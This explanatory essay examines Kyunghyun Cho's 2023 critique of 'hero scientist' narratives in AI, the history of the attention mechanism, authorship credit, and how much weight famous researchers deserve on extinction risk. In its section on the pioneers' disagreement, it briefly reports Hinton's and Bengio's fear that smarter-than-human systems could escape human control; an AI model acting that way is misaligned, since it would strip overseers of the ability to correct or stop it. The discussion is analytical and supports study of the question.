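# Kyunghyun Cho's critique of "hero scientist" narratives in AI

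## What Cho said in 2023 and what prompted it

Kyunghyun Cho is a computer scientist at New York University (NYU) who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software learns from data. In June 2023 he told the technology news site VentureBeat that a "hero scientist narrative" had returned to public discussion of AI. Such a narrative credits scientific progress to a few exceptional people, whose opinions then receive special weight. Cho was referring mainly to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both signed a warning that AI might cause human extinction. He thought the narrative misrepresented how AI research happens. He also thought it was harmful, because it came with talk of doom and left little room to discuss the good and bad things AI was already doing.

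Cho made the critique in only a few answers in one interview, which VentureBeat edited for length and clarity, so any fuller version of the argument is partly a reconstruction.

### Cho and the deep learning pioneers

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their research on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn by adjusting large numbers of internal settings. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, called the award computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize. Journalists often call the three men the "godfathers" of deep learning, which is the use of neural networks with many layers.

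Cho has worked closely with two of them. According to his own biography, Cho earned his doctorate at Aalto University in Finland in 2014 and was a postdoctoral researcher under Bengio in Montreal until the summer of 2015. During that period, *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) described the mechanism now known as attention, which lets a translation program pick out the words in the original sentence that are relevant to each word it writes. The work helped lead to the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and other large language models. Cho later spent three years at Facebook's AI research laboratory, and he now co-directs a laboratory at NYU with LeCun.

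At the time of the interview, Cho was an associate professor and spent half his working time at the biotechnology company Genentech, which had bought Prescient Design, a drug design firm he co-founded in 2021. He left Genentech in January 2026. He is still at NYU, where he holds a chair in health statistics, and is also co-founder and chief executive of Ortet, an AI laboratory for health. Ortet (2026) announced its launch in September 2026 with a $500 million commitment from the health technology firm Thoreau.

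### The spring of 2023

Cho was reacting to about ten weeks of public warnings. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter's concerns ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control over civilisation. By early May it had 27,565 signatures, though not Hinton's. The Institute's list of the most prominent signatories began with Bengio, identified as a "Turing Prize winner", followed closely by Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

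On 1 May the *New York Times* published an interview in which Hinton said he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Prakash reported in *Fortune* that Hinton regretted his life's work. Most of the dangers in that account were near-term: fabricated images and text, disappearing jobs, and misuse by "bad actors". But Hinton also thought general-purpose AI might take 20 years or less, whereas until recently he had expected it in 20 to 50. Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

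Later in May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified about regulating AI before a Senate subcommittee, and Cho read the whole transcript. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* that VentureBeat asked him about: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Researchers call this existential risk, meaning the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe.

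*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of its release. Hinton is listed first and Bengio second, but LeCun had not signed. The next names are the heads of three leading AI companies: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Further down are a congressman, Bill Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, and professors from universities in China.

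The sentence contains no argument, estimate of probability or proposal. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that this was deliberate, because a short text could unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and remedies. As a result, readers have little to go on except the names. The organisers understood the value of those names and showed the text to a few high-profile experts, including Hinton, before it reached the major laboratories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) introduced Hinton and Bengio as Turing Award winners in its first sentence and later noted that they were the two most cited computer scientists in the world. The release also called it crucial to address the harm that AI was already doing.

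### The interview

The interview grew out of a dinner in New York. According to VentureBeat's reporter, the host was Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, who had signed the March letter and confided to the guests that he was working on another with even more high-profile signatories. Cho was a guest and said little at the dinner, but he said more after the Statement came out.

Cho began with the letters. He said there were too many and that he had never signed one, because he was careful about where he put his name and did not understand why others signed "so lightly". He complained that nobody at the Senate hearing had offered a proposal on either the immediate harms of AI or its immediate benefits, and said that talk of existential risk was "sucking the air out of the room". Immediate harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as bias, misinformation and job loss. Cho's own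 example of a harm was military use, which he said was happening now, and his example of a benefit was a fairer health care system.

Asked why, Cho said that doom makes a great story and that people have always been fascinated by things that are as clever as they are but different. He blamed scientists and policymakers, who are supposed to be critical of apparent advances but were letting themselves get excited by hope or fear. He did not blame the public.

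VentureBeat then pointed out that Hinton and Bengio had signed the Statement. Cho replied that he had "immense respect" for Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, and had studied under and worked with them. He said they were entitled to their assessments. Judging a future danger, he said, requires choosing a probability for each possible outcome and a measure of how good or bad it would be. He accepted that these choices are always partly subjective, unlike results in the hard sciences.

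The prominence of the two men, especially in the media, troubled Cho. He called it a typical case of "heroism in science" and the opposite of what had happened in machine learning. (His exact target is slightly uncertain because an editor inserted the words "the repeated emphasis on" into the key sentence.) He said that no scientist has ever stayed in a laboratory for 20 years and then walked out with AGI, and that the work had always been a joint effort by thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands, over decades.

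In 2023, Cho said he had changed his mind about hero stories. When people used to complain to him about them, he saw no problem with telling a fun story. He now saw harm in it "in a way that I never thought about". Research still worked the same way, but in his view people now told the story alongside predictions of catastrophe.

Cho did not want to answer with a letter of his own. He wanted the public, particularly schoolchildren, to see the steady run of small successes in which AI does some good, and he described his research on health care and drug design as his own contribution. His view has stayed consistent. NEJM AI's *AI’s Next Frontier with Dr. Kyunghyun Cho* (2026), a podcast for clinicians, summarised his message as pragmatic: AI should help health care run better, with more effort on predicting everyday hospital operations and less on rare diagnostic puzzles.

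Cho did not mention the Turing Award in the interview. The award figured in the Center's publicity and in the press, and it fits his complaint well, but any criticism of prizes goes beyond what he said. He also did not argue that extinction is impossible. He listed "potential rogue AI" with nuclear weapons and climate change among things that "of course" can be dangerous, and he said it would be ridiculous to publish a letter claiming there was absolutely no chance of it. He did reject flat predictions that AI will kill everyone or cure everything. VentureBeat's headline, *Top AI researcher dismisses AI ‘extinction’ fears, challenges ‘hero scientist’ narrative* (2023), is stronger than his words, because he dismissed the certainty and volume of the fears more than the possibility of extinction.

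### The argument in four premises

Put in order, Cho's remarks suggest an argument with four premises:

1. AI research is collective.
2. The press and open letters present it as the work of a few.
3. This gives the few an authority on risk that their science does not confer.
4. That authority, joined to a gripping story of doom, crowds out present harms and benefits.

Cho said explicitly that AI research is collective. His claim could support the view that credit for an advance belongs to the many people and earlier results that produced it, though he did not discuss how to divide credit in practice.

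He also said that the press and the letters favour a few names. His only evidence was the remark that "in these letters, they always put Geoff and Yoshua at the top". Hinton and Bengio did head the Statement on AI Risk, but the March letter listed Bengio first and did not include Hinton. The order of names is weak evidence in any case, because a list of signatories shows who is worried about the technology, not who built it. The Center for AI Safety's press release supports him better. It described David Silver and Ilya Sutskever as "the scientists behind" AlphaGo, the program that beat champion players of the board game Go, and "every version of GPT", although large teams built those systems.

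The premise that eminence in machine learning doesn't make someone a reliable judge of extinction risk is mostly a reconstruction. Cho never said it explicitly. He came near it when he said that the pioneers are "all just individuals" and that judgements of risk are partly subjective. He came closer when he declined to give his own view of the risk, saying his authority was "not well-calibrated". Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they turn out to be right. The warning against taking any one person's word "as gospel" is the reporter's paraphrase.

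Cho stated only half of the crowding-out argument. His remark about the air in the room is a form of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to immediate harms. He also objected to hero worship "combined with" doom, but did not explain how the two combine. The reconstruction adds the causal link that warnings of extinction push other subjects aside partly because famous scientists deliver them. Without that link, Cho's remarks are two separate complaints, one about how people tell the history of AI and one about what legislators talk about.

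Proof that AI research is collective would not settle how far to trust Hinton or Bengio on risk, because people might judge a technology's dangers well or badly regardless of how much they contributed to it. The answer depends on what the two know about risk, and Cho's remarks on subjectivity are more relevant to that than his remarks on teamwork.

### Reception

VentureBeat reported in a follow-up column that the interview drew tens of thousands of views and hundreds of shares on Twitter within about a week. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called Cho's comments a "sensible attitude". Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind, "pretty much" agreed with them, and Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, found them "very good" and thoughtful. These reactions show that prominent researchers were divided over the warnings. They are weak evidence of how the field as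 a whole received Cho's view, because VentureBeat had published the interview itself, chose which reactions to report, and quoted no critics.

The endorsements also put Cho in an awkward position. VentureBeat had promoted a complaint about scientific celebrity as the opinion of a "top AI researcher", stressed his foundational work, and then cited the approval of famous people, including Turing Award winner Yann LeCun. Cho did not write the headline, and the coverage doesn't make him wrong; if anything, it is a small example of the habit he described. But by his argument, LeCun's endorsement deserves no more automatic weight than Hinton's signature.

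The habit has continued since. Ortet's launch announcement called Cho an "AI pioneer", and the host of SuperDataScience's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho* introduced him as one of the world's "leading AI luminaries", with 200,000 citations. NEJM AI credited him with co-authoring "a landmark 2014 paper that introduced neural machine translation", the use of a single neural network to translate whole sentences. But in their own paper that year, Bahdanau and colleagues described the approach as newly emerging and attributed it to Kalchbrenner and Blunsom in 2013 and two other groups in 2014, one of which included Cho.

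## Who gets credit for advances in AI

Cho helped invent the attention mechanism, so its history is a good test of his claims that AI research is collective and that people describe it as the work of a few. All three inventors have since given accounts of how it came about.

### How attention works

In early neural translation programs, an encoder compressed the source sentence into a single fixed-length list of numbers, and a decoder wrote the translation from that list. This worked poorly for long sentences. In one test by Bahdanau and colleagues, such a program translated a doctor's "status as a health care worker" into the French for "state of health".

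With attention, the encoder keeps a separate list of numbers for each source word, describing the word and its surroundings. Before the decoder writes each new word, a small neural network scores every source word for how relevant it is at that moment. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. For three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the powers are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The decoder takes the weighted average of the words' lists and uses it to help choose the next word.

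Because the weights change smoothly with the scores, the program can learn the scoring from example translations, along with everything else. Nobody has to mark which French word matches which English one.

The program scored 26.75 with attention and 17.82 without it on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. Both versions were trained on the same text. An older system built from separately tuned parts scored higher, at 33.30. On sentences without rare words, a version with attention that trained longer scored 36.15, narrowly beating the older system's 35.63.

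### The invention in Montreal

In December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy published an email in which Dzmitry Bahdanau, first author of the 2014 paper, recalled the invention of attention. Turing Post's *What Is the Attention Mechanism?* quotes part of the email and adds an account by Bengio. Cho gave his own version to SuperDataScience in March 2026.

When Cho arrived in Montreal in August 2013, Bengio offered him four projects. Cho chose machine translation, though two of the others were close to his earlier research. He had no training in translation, and he doubted that anyone else in the laboratory had any. But Bengio was convinced that neural networks would solve it, and he sent visiting student interns to Cho, who ran the project.

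Bahdanau was one of those interns. He was sceptical about squeezing a whole sentence into one list of numbers, but he wanted a PhD place, so he focused on writing code and fixing bugs. Once he had an offer, he turned to the bottleneck. His first design had two "cursors", one moving through the source sentence and one through the translation, and resembled an earlier model by the researcher Alex Graves. It suited translation poorly and was too complex to finish during the internship. He then made the two cursors move in step. This worked, but he found it inelegant. Finally, he thought of letting the decoder learn where to put the cursor. The idea came from his English exercises at school, when his gaze had moved back and forth between the two texts.

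Cho remembers the morning when Bahdanau explained the idea on paper. Cho had come in with his own, but about halfway through he could tell that Bahdanau's would work. He never mentioned his own, which he now calls "so primitive". Within three or four days Bahdanau's program was running and the team could see that it worked. They hurried to publish because Ilya Sutskever's team at Google had a rival translation system running on eight GPUs, while theirs ran on one. Cho says Google's execution was "so much better", and that a university group had to look for a better algorithm instead of more data or computing power.

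These recollections contain mistakes. Bahdanau recalls that Bengio added the word "attention" to the paper's conclusion in one of the final drafts, but the word appears on the fourth page, not in the conclusion. Bengio says the group knew of earlier research on attending to parts of an image. He also points to still older work in cognitive science, but Bahdanau says that work did not influence the idea.

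Bahdanau and Cho agree, however, on who did what, and neither account is self-serving. Cho credits Bahdanau, then an intern, with the central idea. Bahdanau credits Bengio's ambitious leadership and Cho's project management as well as his own creativity and programming.

### Many contributors, unequal contributions

When Cho describes research as collective, he could mean that many people contributed to an advance, that they contributed equally, or that no individual was indispensable. Each claim needs its own evidence.

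Many people contributed to the development of attention. "Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" has three authors, who thank five colleagues by name and the developers of the software they used. Their encoder uses a bidirectional design from 1997, and they acknowledge that Graves used a similar alignment method in 2013 to generate handwriting. Other researchers later made attention the core of the transformer, a use that Bahdanau says he did not foresee.

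Cho had described the field this way before 2023. *My opening statement at the ICML 2022 Debate* (Cho, 2022) traces next-word prediction, the task that trains large language models, from Claude Shannon in 1950 through IBM's translation researchers in the 1980s to Bengio's language models in the 1990s and beyond. The debate had assigned Cho a side, so the speech is partly advocacy. But he was just as modest about himself in *Leading with generosity* (Davidson, 2021), an interview in which he attributed much of his success to "being in the right place at the right time with the right people".

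The contributions to attention were not equal, though. Bahdanau had the central idea, after discarding two others, while several interns and Cho himself were trying different things. Saying only that "the Montreal laboratory invented attention" would leave out Bahdanau's particular role.

In a 2017 blog post, the machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers used a thought experiment to show how unevenly credit for a collective effort can be divided. He assumed that having ideas, communicating them and making them work deserve equal shares of the credit. If one person has all the ideas, 1,000 people explain them and another 1,000 put them into practice, the person with the ideas gets a third of the credit and everyone else gets one three-thousandth each. A different split between the three kinds of work would change the numbers, but one person can still deserve far more credit than anyone else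 for an advance that depends on 2,001 people.

Bahdanau does not think he was indispensable. He told Karpathy that the idea was inevitable because it suits deep learning so naturally and needed only fast enough GPUs. The timing supports his view. The Montreal paper appeared in September 2014. *Neural Turing Machines*, by Graves and colleagues at Google DeepMind, and *Memory Networks*, by Jason Weston and colleagues at Facebook, followed in October. Both described similar mechanisms for reading from a memory, and Bahdanau says neither influenced his paper.

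Near-ties of this kind are common in AI. Cho's 2022 speech mentioned two papers from around 2010, one from Toronto and one from Montreal, that separately showed the promise of the rectified linear unit, a simple function now standard in neural networks. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that in November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of the same 1979 conjecture in complexity theory within hours of each other.

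Such ties are most likely when rivals have similar new tools and are working on the same problem. They suggest that if Bahdanau had stayed in Germany, someone else would have published attention within months, though the field may still have needed at least one of the few groups that were close to the idea.

### Cho's "visionaries"

In his 2026 account, Cho called Bengio, LeCun, Hinton and Jürgen Schmidhuber "the visionaries" and said they had foreseen everything happening now 30 or 40 years ago. Schmidhuber is a German computer scientist known for his research on neural networks with memory. Cho also said Bengio "was so right" to suggest that machine translation was the next problem to tackle.

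This is compatible up to a point with Cho's complaint three years earlier about "heroism in science", though it sounds odd coming from him. He respected the pioneers in 2023 too, and he never denied that some researchers see further than others. Choosing a fruitful problem is also a contribution, and Cho would probably not have worked on translation if Bengio had not chosen it.

But calling the four men "visionaries" goes further than respecting them. It implies that they foresaw everything decades ago, which is a typical hero story, and details Cho himself gives weaken it. Bengio offered Cho four projects, and people credit Bengio with foresight because Cho happened to pick the one that became famous. Google's team was also working on translation at the time. However, Bengio kept sending interns to the translation project, which looks more like conviction than a lucky guess.

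Perhaps Cho accepts heroes when telling the field's history and objects only when people treat them as guides to its future. That position is hard to hold consistently, because if Bengio really foresaw 30 years of progress, his forecasts would seem to deserve some extra weight.

### Priority disputes and prizes

Schmidhuber has a long-standing complaint about credit that is quite different from Cho's. Immediately after Karpathy's post, he said that attention had first appeared in a 1992 paper of his, in which one neural network learns to adjust the rapidly changing connections of another. A 2021 paper he co-wrote showed that this method is mathematically equivalent to a simplified form of the attention used in some transformers. Turing Post accepted the similarity but found no evidence that the earlier work had directly influenced the Montreal team.

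So Schmidhuber has a good claim to an early version of the idea, but a much weaker claim to credit for its later effects. Dettmers drew the same distinction with an imaginary genius who writes down every possible discovery, locks the notes away and dies. The genius had every idea first but had almost no effect on what anyone else did. Schmidhuber's case is less extreme because he did publish, but publishing first does not show that he influenced later work.

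He wants credit to go to different individuals, often himself, though he has also championed neglected pioneers such as Alexey Ivakhnenko, who trained multi-layer networks in Soviet Ukraine in the 1960s. Cho objects to the public having a short list of founders at all, and accepting these corrections would only change some of the names on it.

Accounts of the attention mechanism support Cho's claim that storytellers favour a few names, though they disagree on which ones. Some researchers call the mechanism "Bahdanau attention". The host of SuperDataScience credited Cho with having "helped pioneer" the transformer, although Cho did not co-write *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced it. Karpathy complained that the 2017 paper receives about 100 times as much attention as the 2014 paper on the attention mechanism.

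Prizes also favour a few names, but their citations credit the winners with less than their reputations suggest. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave Hinton, Bengio and LeCun the 2018 Turing Award for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that made deep neural networks a critical part of computing. The ACM's longer description of the award credits Bengio's group, not Bengio alone, with introducing a form of attention.

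Hinton's 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, which he shared with John Hopfield, was for "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". It mainly recognised his work with David Ackley and Terrence Sejnowski in the 1980s to develop the Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network. Neither citation credits anyone with building modern AI. But a Nobel can have at most three winners, so it will always make it look as though fewer people contributed to a field than did.

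### Papers signed by a company

In 2026 OpenAI went to the opposite extreme and began to publish mathematics without naming individual authors. In May it announced a solution to a famous problem posed by Paul Erdős, about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart, and listed only "OpenAI" as the author. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounted in Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had objected when a fellow blogger named the researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof. Bubeck said the whole company had achieved the result, and that it was wrong to single out the people "at the end of the funnel".

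Cho might have said the same. But Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes a different reason that OpenAI gave later. The company said that its system had generated the mathematical arguments, so claiming human authorship would misrepresent how the result came about. Employees had helped prepare the manuscripts, and OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness. Bubeck's reason was that there were too many human contributors to name only a few, whereas the later reason implies that none of them was an author.

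Many mathematicians reject that conclusion. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, states that authors are human. The ACM, which awards the Turing Award, requires every author of its papers to be an identifiable person who made a substantial contribution and takes full responsibility for the work. It does not currently permit collective authorship.

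A paper can credit a large group and still name its members. Fortnow agreed with Bubeck about the Erdős paper, but he compared it with the paper that verified the Higgs boson. That paper has only "ATLAS Collaboration" on its author line, but it lists nearly 3,000 people at the end. Fortnow thought OpenAI should do the same if it published formally.

Without such a list, readers cannot tell who chose the problem, who checked the proof or whom to ask about a mistake. Young researchers also lose the evidence that gets them jobs. Etingof and Gerovitch argue in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that mathematics should in any case give up its "ownership culture" of priority and publication records, and that universities should judge candidates more by talks, discussion and mentoring. If that happened, being left off the list would do less damage to a researcher's career.

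Listing a company as the author does not give Cho what he wanted either, because most of the thousands of people he had in mind never worked for OpenAI. It gives one company the credit and makes that company the hero. It also hides the kind of detail that makes the history of attention worth knowing. If the 2014 paper had listed only the Université de Montréal as its author, few people would know that an intern had the idea, and Karpathy would not have known whom to ask.

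## Whether scientific fame gives authority on AI risk

Readers who know that Bahdanau had the central idea for the attention mechanism know whom to ask about it, but this doesn't help them decide whom to believe about extinction. Philosophers use the term epistemic authority for the standing that makes it reasonable for others to believe something because a particular person says it. Cho's third premise is that hero stories give Hinton and Bengio this standing on AI risk, although their scientific work does not.

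Some writers treat scientific honours as evidence about risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Bengio's 20% estimate of a catastrophic outcome and introduces him as "a Turing Award recipient and the most cited living scientist". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues more modestly that because so many leading experts signed the Statement on AI Risk, people should take their warnings seriously, even if they think the fears are probably unfounded. That is easier to defend, since people can take a warning seriously by looking into it without believing it.

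### Probability and value

Cho used two terms from decision theory when he said that judgements of risk are partly subjective. A "distribution" gives the probability of each outcome, and a "utility function" gives how good or bad each outcome would be. Multiplying an outcome's probability by its value gives a rough measure of how much a danger matters.

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction and gives extinction a badness weight of 100. Ben puts the chance at 0.5% but gives extinction a weight of 1,000, perhaps because he also counts future generations who would never be born. Multiplying probability by weight gives 5 for both, so they agree on how much the danger matters even though their probabilities differ tenfold. If Carla shares Ana's probability and Ben's weight, she gets 50.

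A signature on the Statement shows that the signatory thinks the result is high enough to make extinction a global priority, but not whether they have Ana's reasons or Ben's. Anyone who adopts Bengio's priorities because of his expertise therefore also adopts some of his values, and a career in neural networks gives him no special insight into how much worse extinction would be than a pandemic.

Cho is right about that much, but probabilities are subjective in a more limited sense than values are. Two reasonable people can start with different probabilities, and we can still learn from events that one forecasts better than the other.

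### What fame tracks

People might trust a pioneer's warning because the pioneer knows how AI systems work, has forecast their progress accurately, or is speaking against their own life's work. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers the first two of these reasons. Its author had a friend who doubted the case for AI risk until Hinton spoke out in May 2023, and wondered whether the friend had been right to change his mind so much.

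Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have worked on neural networks for decades, so they understand the technology. The essay argues that they therefore deserve as much trust as any other expert in deep learning, but less than the people who build the newest models, at least on how those models work. Fame is a poor guide to who understands current systems because it comes late. Hinton received his Nobel Prize about four decades after the research behind it, while many of the people who know most about current systems are employees with no public reputation.

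Forecasting is harder to assess. The pioneers made one famous bet, on neural networks, and stuck to it when most researchers preferred programs that followed explicit logical rules. The essay credits them for this but adds that they may have been right for the wrong reason. They were attracted by the networks' resemblance to the brain, whereas the author thinks the networks succeed because they represent information richly. A commenter replied that the pioneers had a good reason to copy the brain, because it was so capable.

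Fame is also subject to a selection effect, since many researchers have spent their careers on an unpopular idea and the public remembers mainly those whose idea worked. One success, picked out afterwards, is weak evidence of how well someone will forecast a different question. The essay also points out that the pioneers, like almost everyone else, failed to foresee how fast AI would advance in the years before 2023. It concludes that people should give the pioneers' views more weight than most other sources, but give any individual's views less weight on AI risk than on most other subjects, because the subject has "no real experts".

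A longer record of forecasts would show whether a pioneer is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance actually happen. Subjective estimates can be tested this way, but the method works badly for extinction, partly because nobody would be left to compare the forecasts if it happened. Survival would also be weak evidence. If Ana had given humanity a 95% chance of surviving the century and Ben had given it 99.5%, survival would favour Ben by only about 1.05 to 1 (99.5 divided by 95).

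So the only practical tests are forecasts of nearer events, and experience in the field does not guarantee accurate forecasts. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies, Stephanie Chan wrote that after a decade of work in AI, its speed still surprised her every few months, even though she kept updating her predictions. Even someone who predicted exactly what AI will be able to do could be wrong about whether people will keep control of it.

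The third reason to trust a pioneer is sincerity, and Hinton's departure from Google is an example. Bojić (2025), in *Risk and responsibility at the frontier of AI*, analysed two long interviews with each of the three pioneers and found that Hinton and Bengio both spoke of anxiety and a duty to warn, while LeCun showed no comparable distress. Someone who gives something up to issue a warning is unlikely to be making a sales pitch. But sincere people can be mistaken, and people who aren't famous can be just as sincere, even if their sacrifices get less notice.

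It is also not always clear whether someone is speaking against their own interests. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw Hubinger's post either as a terrible blunder or as deliberate "fear marketing" shortly before the company sold shares to the public. Coxon and Hubinger had recent, direct knowledge of the systems, and Coxon had given up his job, so both had good claims to be heard without a Turing Award. Even so, Semafor's headline the next day put the pioneers first: *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers,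 2026).

### The pioneers disagree

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have similar honours but very different views on AI risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Hinton's estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 10–20%, Bengio's as 20% and LeCun's as less than 0.01%. The comparison is rough because people use such numbers for different things, including extinction and a permanent loss of human control, but different definitions are unlikely to explain why Bengio's figure is more than 2,000 times LeCun's.

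Their interviews show the same division. Bojić counted 28 passages on existential and long-term risk in Hinton's two interviews and five in LeCun's. LeCun did not endorse a risk of extinction in any of the five. These counts measure emphasis rather than belief, and they partly reflect what the interviewers asked. Bengio's views changed between 2024, when he expected superhuman AI in 5 to 20 years, and 2025, when he expected it in 2 to 10. LeCun's changed little between March and December 2024. TIME's *Yann LeCun* reported that he had earlier dismissed existential fears as "preposterous".

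Famous people in AI disagree about extinction risk, so citing more of them doesn't resolve the dispute. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, thought the talk of extinction was vastly exaggerated. Ng had taught machine learning to Sam Altman, who signed the Statement.

Someone who wants to defer to the three pioneers could average their estimates, but the result depends on the method, and the pioneers' reputations don't show which method is right. If the estimates are 15% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and 0.01% for LeCun, the ordinary average is about 12%. Another standard method converts each probability into odds, multiplies the three together and takes the cube root. This gives LeCun's very low figure much more influence, and the result is about 1.6%.

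Both results are still high for an event as serious as the end of humanity, so the disagreement does not make the warnings worthless. The disagreement is a reason to study the risk, but it cannot determine how much to sacrifice to reduce it.

The reasons behind the estimates are more useful than the estimates themselves. In the interviews that Bojić studied, LeCun argued that an AI system would try to dominate people only if it had "hard-wired drives" to do so, and that engineers can leave those out. Hinton and Bengio fear that systems smarter than people could escape human control even if nobody intended it. Researchers can investigate whether this could happen, and their results do not depend on who raised the question first.

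### How many researchers are worried

One reply to Cho is that hundreds of people signed the Statement, so it is unfair to treat the warnings as the personal opinion of two heroes, Hinton and Bengio. That objection is fair, but the number of signatories is good evidence only if they studied the question independently. If most signed because they trusted Hinton, their signatures add little to the evidence of his own opinion. The signatories probably included both kinds of people.

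AI systems are an extreme example of agreement without independence. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question about extinction. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. The models probably agree because they were trained on much of the same writing, including the published opinions of people like Hinton.

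Surveys avoid some of these problems because they also reach researchers who would never sign a letter. They can also test Cho's claim that the people driving the talk of extinction are loud but "still a fringe group". He said this when VentureBeat asked about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its donors paid for much of the work on AI risk. Cho was criticizing people in Silicon Valley with a "savior complex", not everyone who worries about extinction. He may well have been right if he meant only committed members of the movement, but "fringe" was already doubtful in 2023 as a description of everyone who takes the risk seriously.

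In October of that year, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", 1,321 of them gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. On a related question, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at everything.

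Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have leaned towards alarm. AI Impacts, the group that ran it, replied in its *FAQ* that it had used four differently worded questions and that the median was 5% on three of them and 10% on the other. This is a good answer to doubts about the wording of any single question, but it does not rule out that worried researchers were more likely to respond.

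Survey results can depend heavily on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to a talk on the subject at Harvard. Before the talk, their average estimate on a very similar question was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average. Self-selection is probably not the only reason for the difference, since the Harvard survey took place more than two years later.

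A larger survey seems to support Cho. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether a public debate dominated by "a few powerful voices" reflected the field's views. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% were most worried about existential risk, which was not among the top ten concerns.

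However, the two surveys measured different things. In the 2026 survey, a small minority of respondents worried mainly about extinction, while in the 2023 survey at least half thought it a real possibility. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Cho's phrase fits people who worry mainly about extinction much better than it fits those who think it a real possibility.

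Concern has probably grown since. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned of "a real risk" that AI development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. It asked the US government to help develop ways to slow the automation of AI research if necessary, but did not mention extinction. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. People can favour a slowdown for many reasons, so the survey doesn't measure how many expect a catastrophe, but it does suggest that concern about the pace of AI is not a fringe view now.

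The worried researchers could still be wrong, because a survey can show that a belief is common among experts but not how good those experts are at forecasting.

### Cho's own reticence

Cho held himself to the standard he suggests for others when he declined to give VentureBeat his own view of the risk, partly because he was "just one individual".

This is consistent with his remark about a fringe group, though it may not seem so, because Cho could judge how many people hold a view without estimating the risk of extinction. He can less easily avoid an estimate when he talks about priorities. Suppose the immediate harms of AI are certain and have a total weight of 3 on Ana's scale, where extinction has a weight of 100. Anyone who puts the immediate harms first must then think that the chance of extinction is below 3%, assuming that the same effort would reduce both problems by the same proportion.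 Ranking the two requires at least a rough idea of the odds, but Cho may want only a fairer share of the discussion for present problems, which would commit him to much less.

His caution is common among academics. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher recalls a meeting held that October by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where academics were reluctant to speculate about the distant future. The paper traces this habit to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad name because earlier researchers had promised too much. Academics who say nothing about extinction therefore do not necessarily think it unlikely. The paper adds that discussing AI's dangers now takes far less speculation because AI can do so much.

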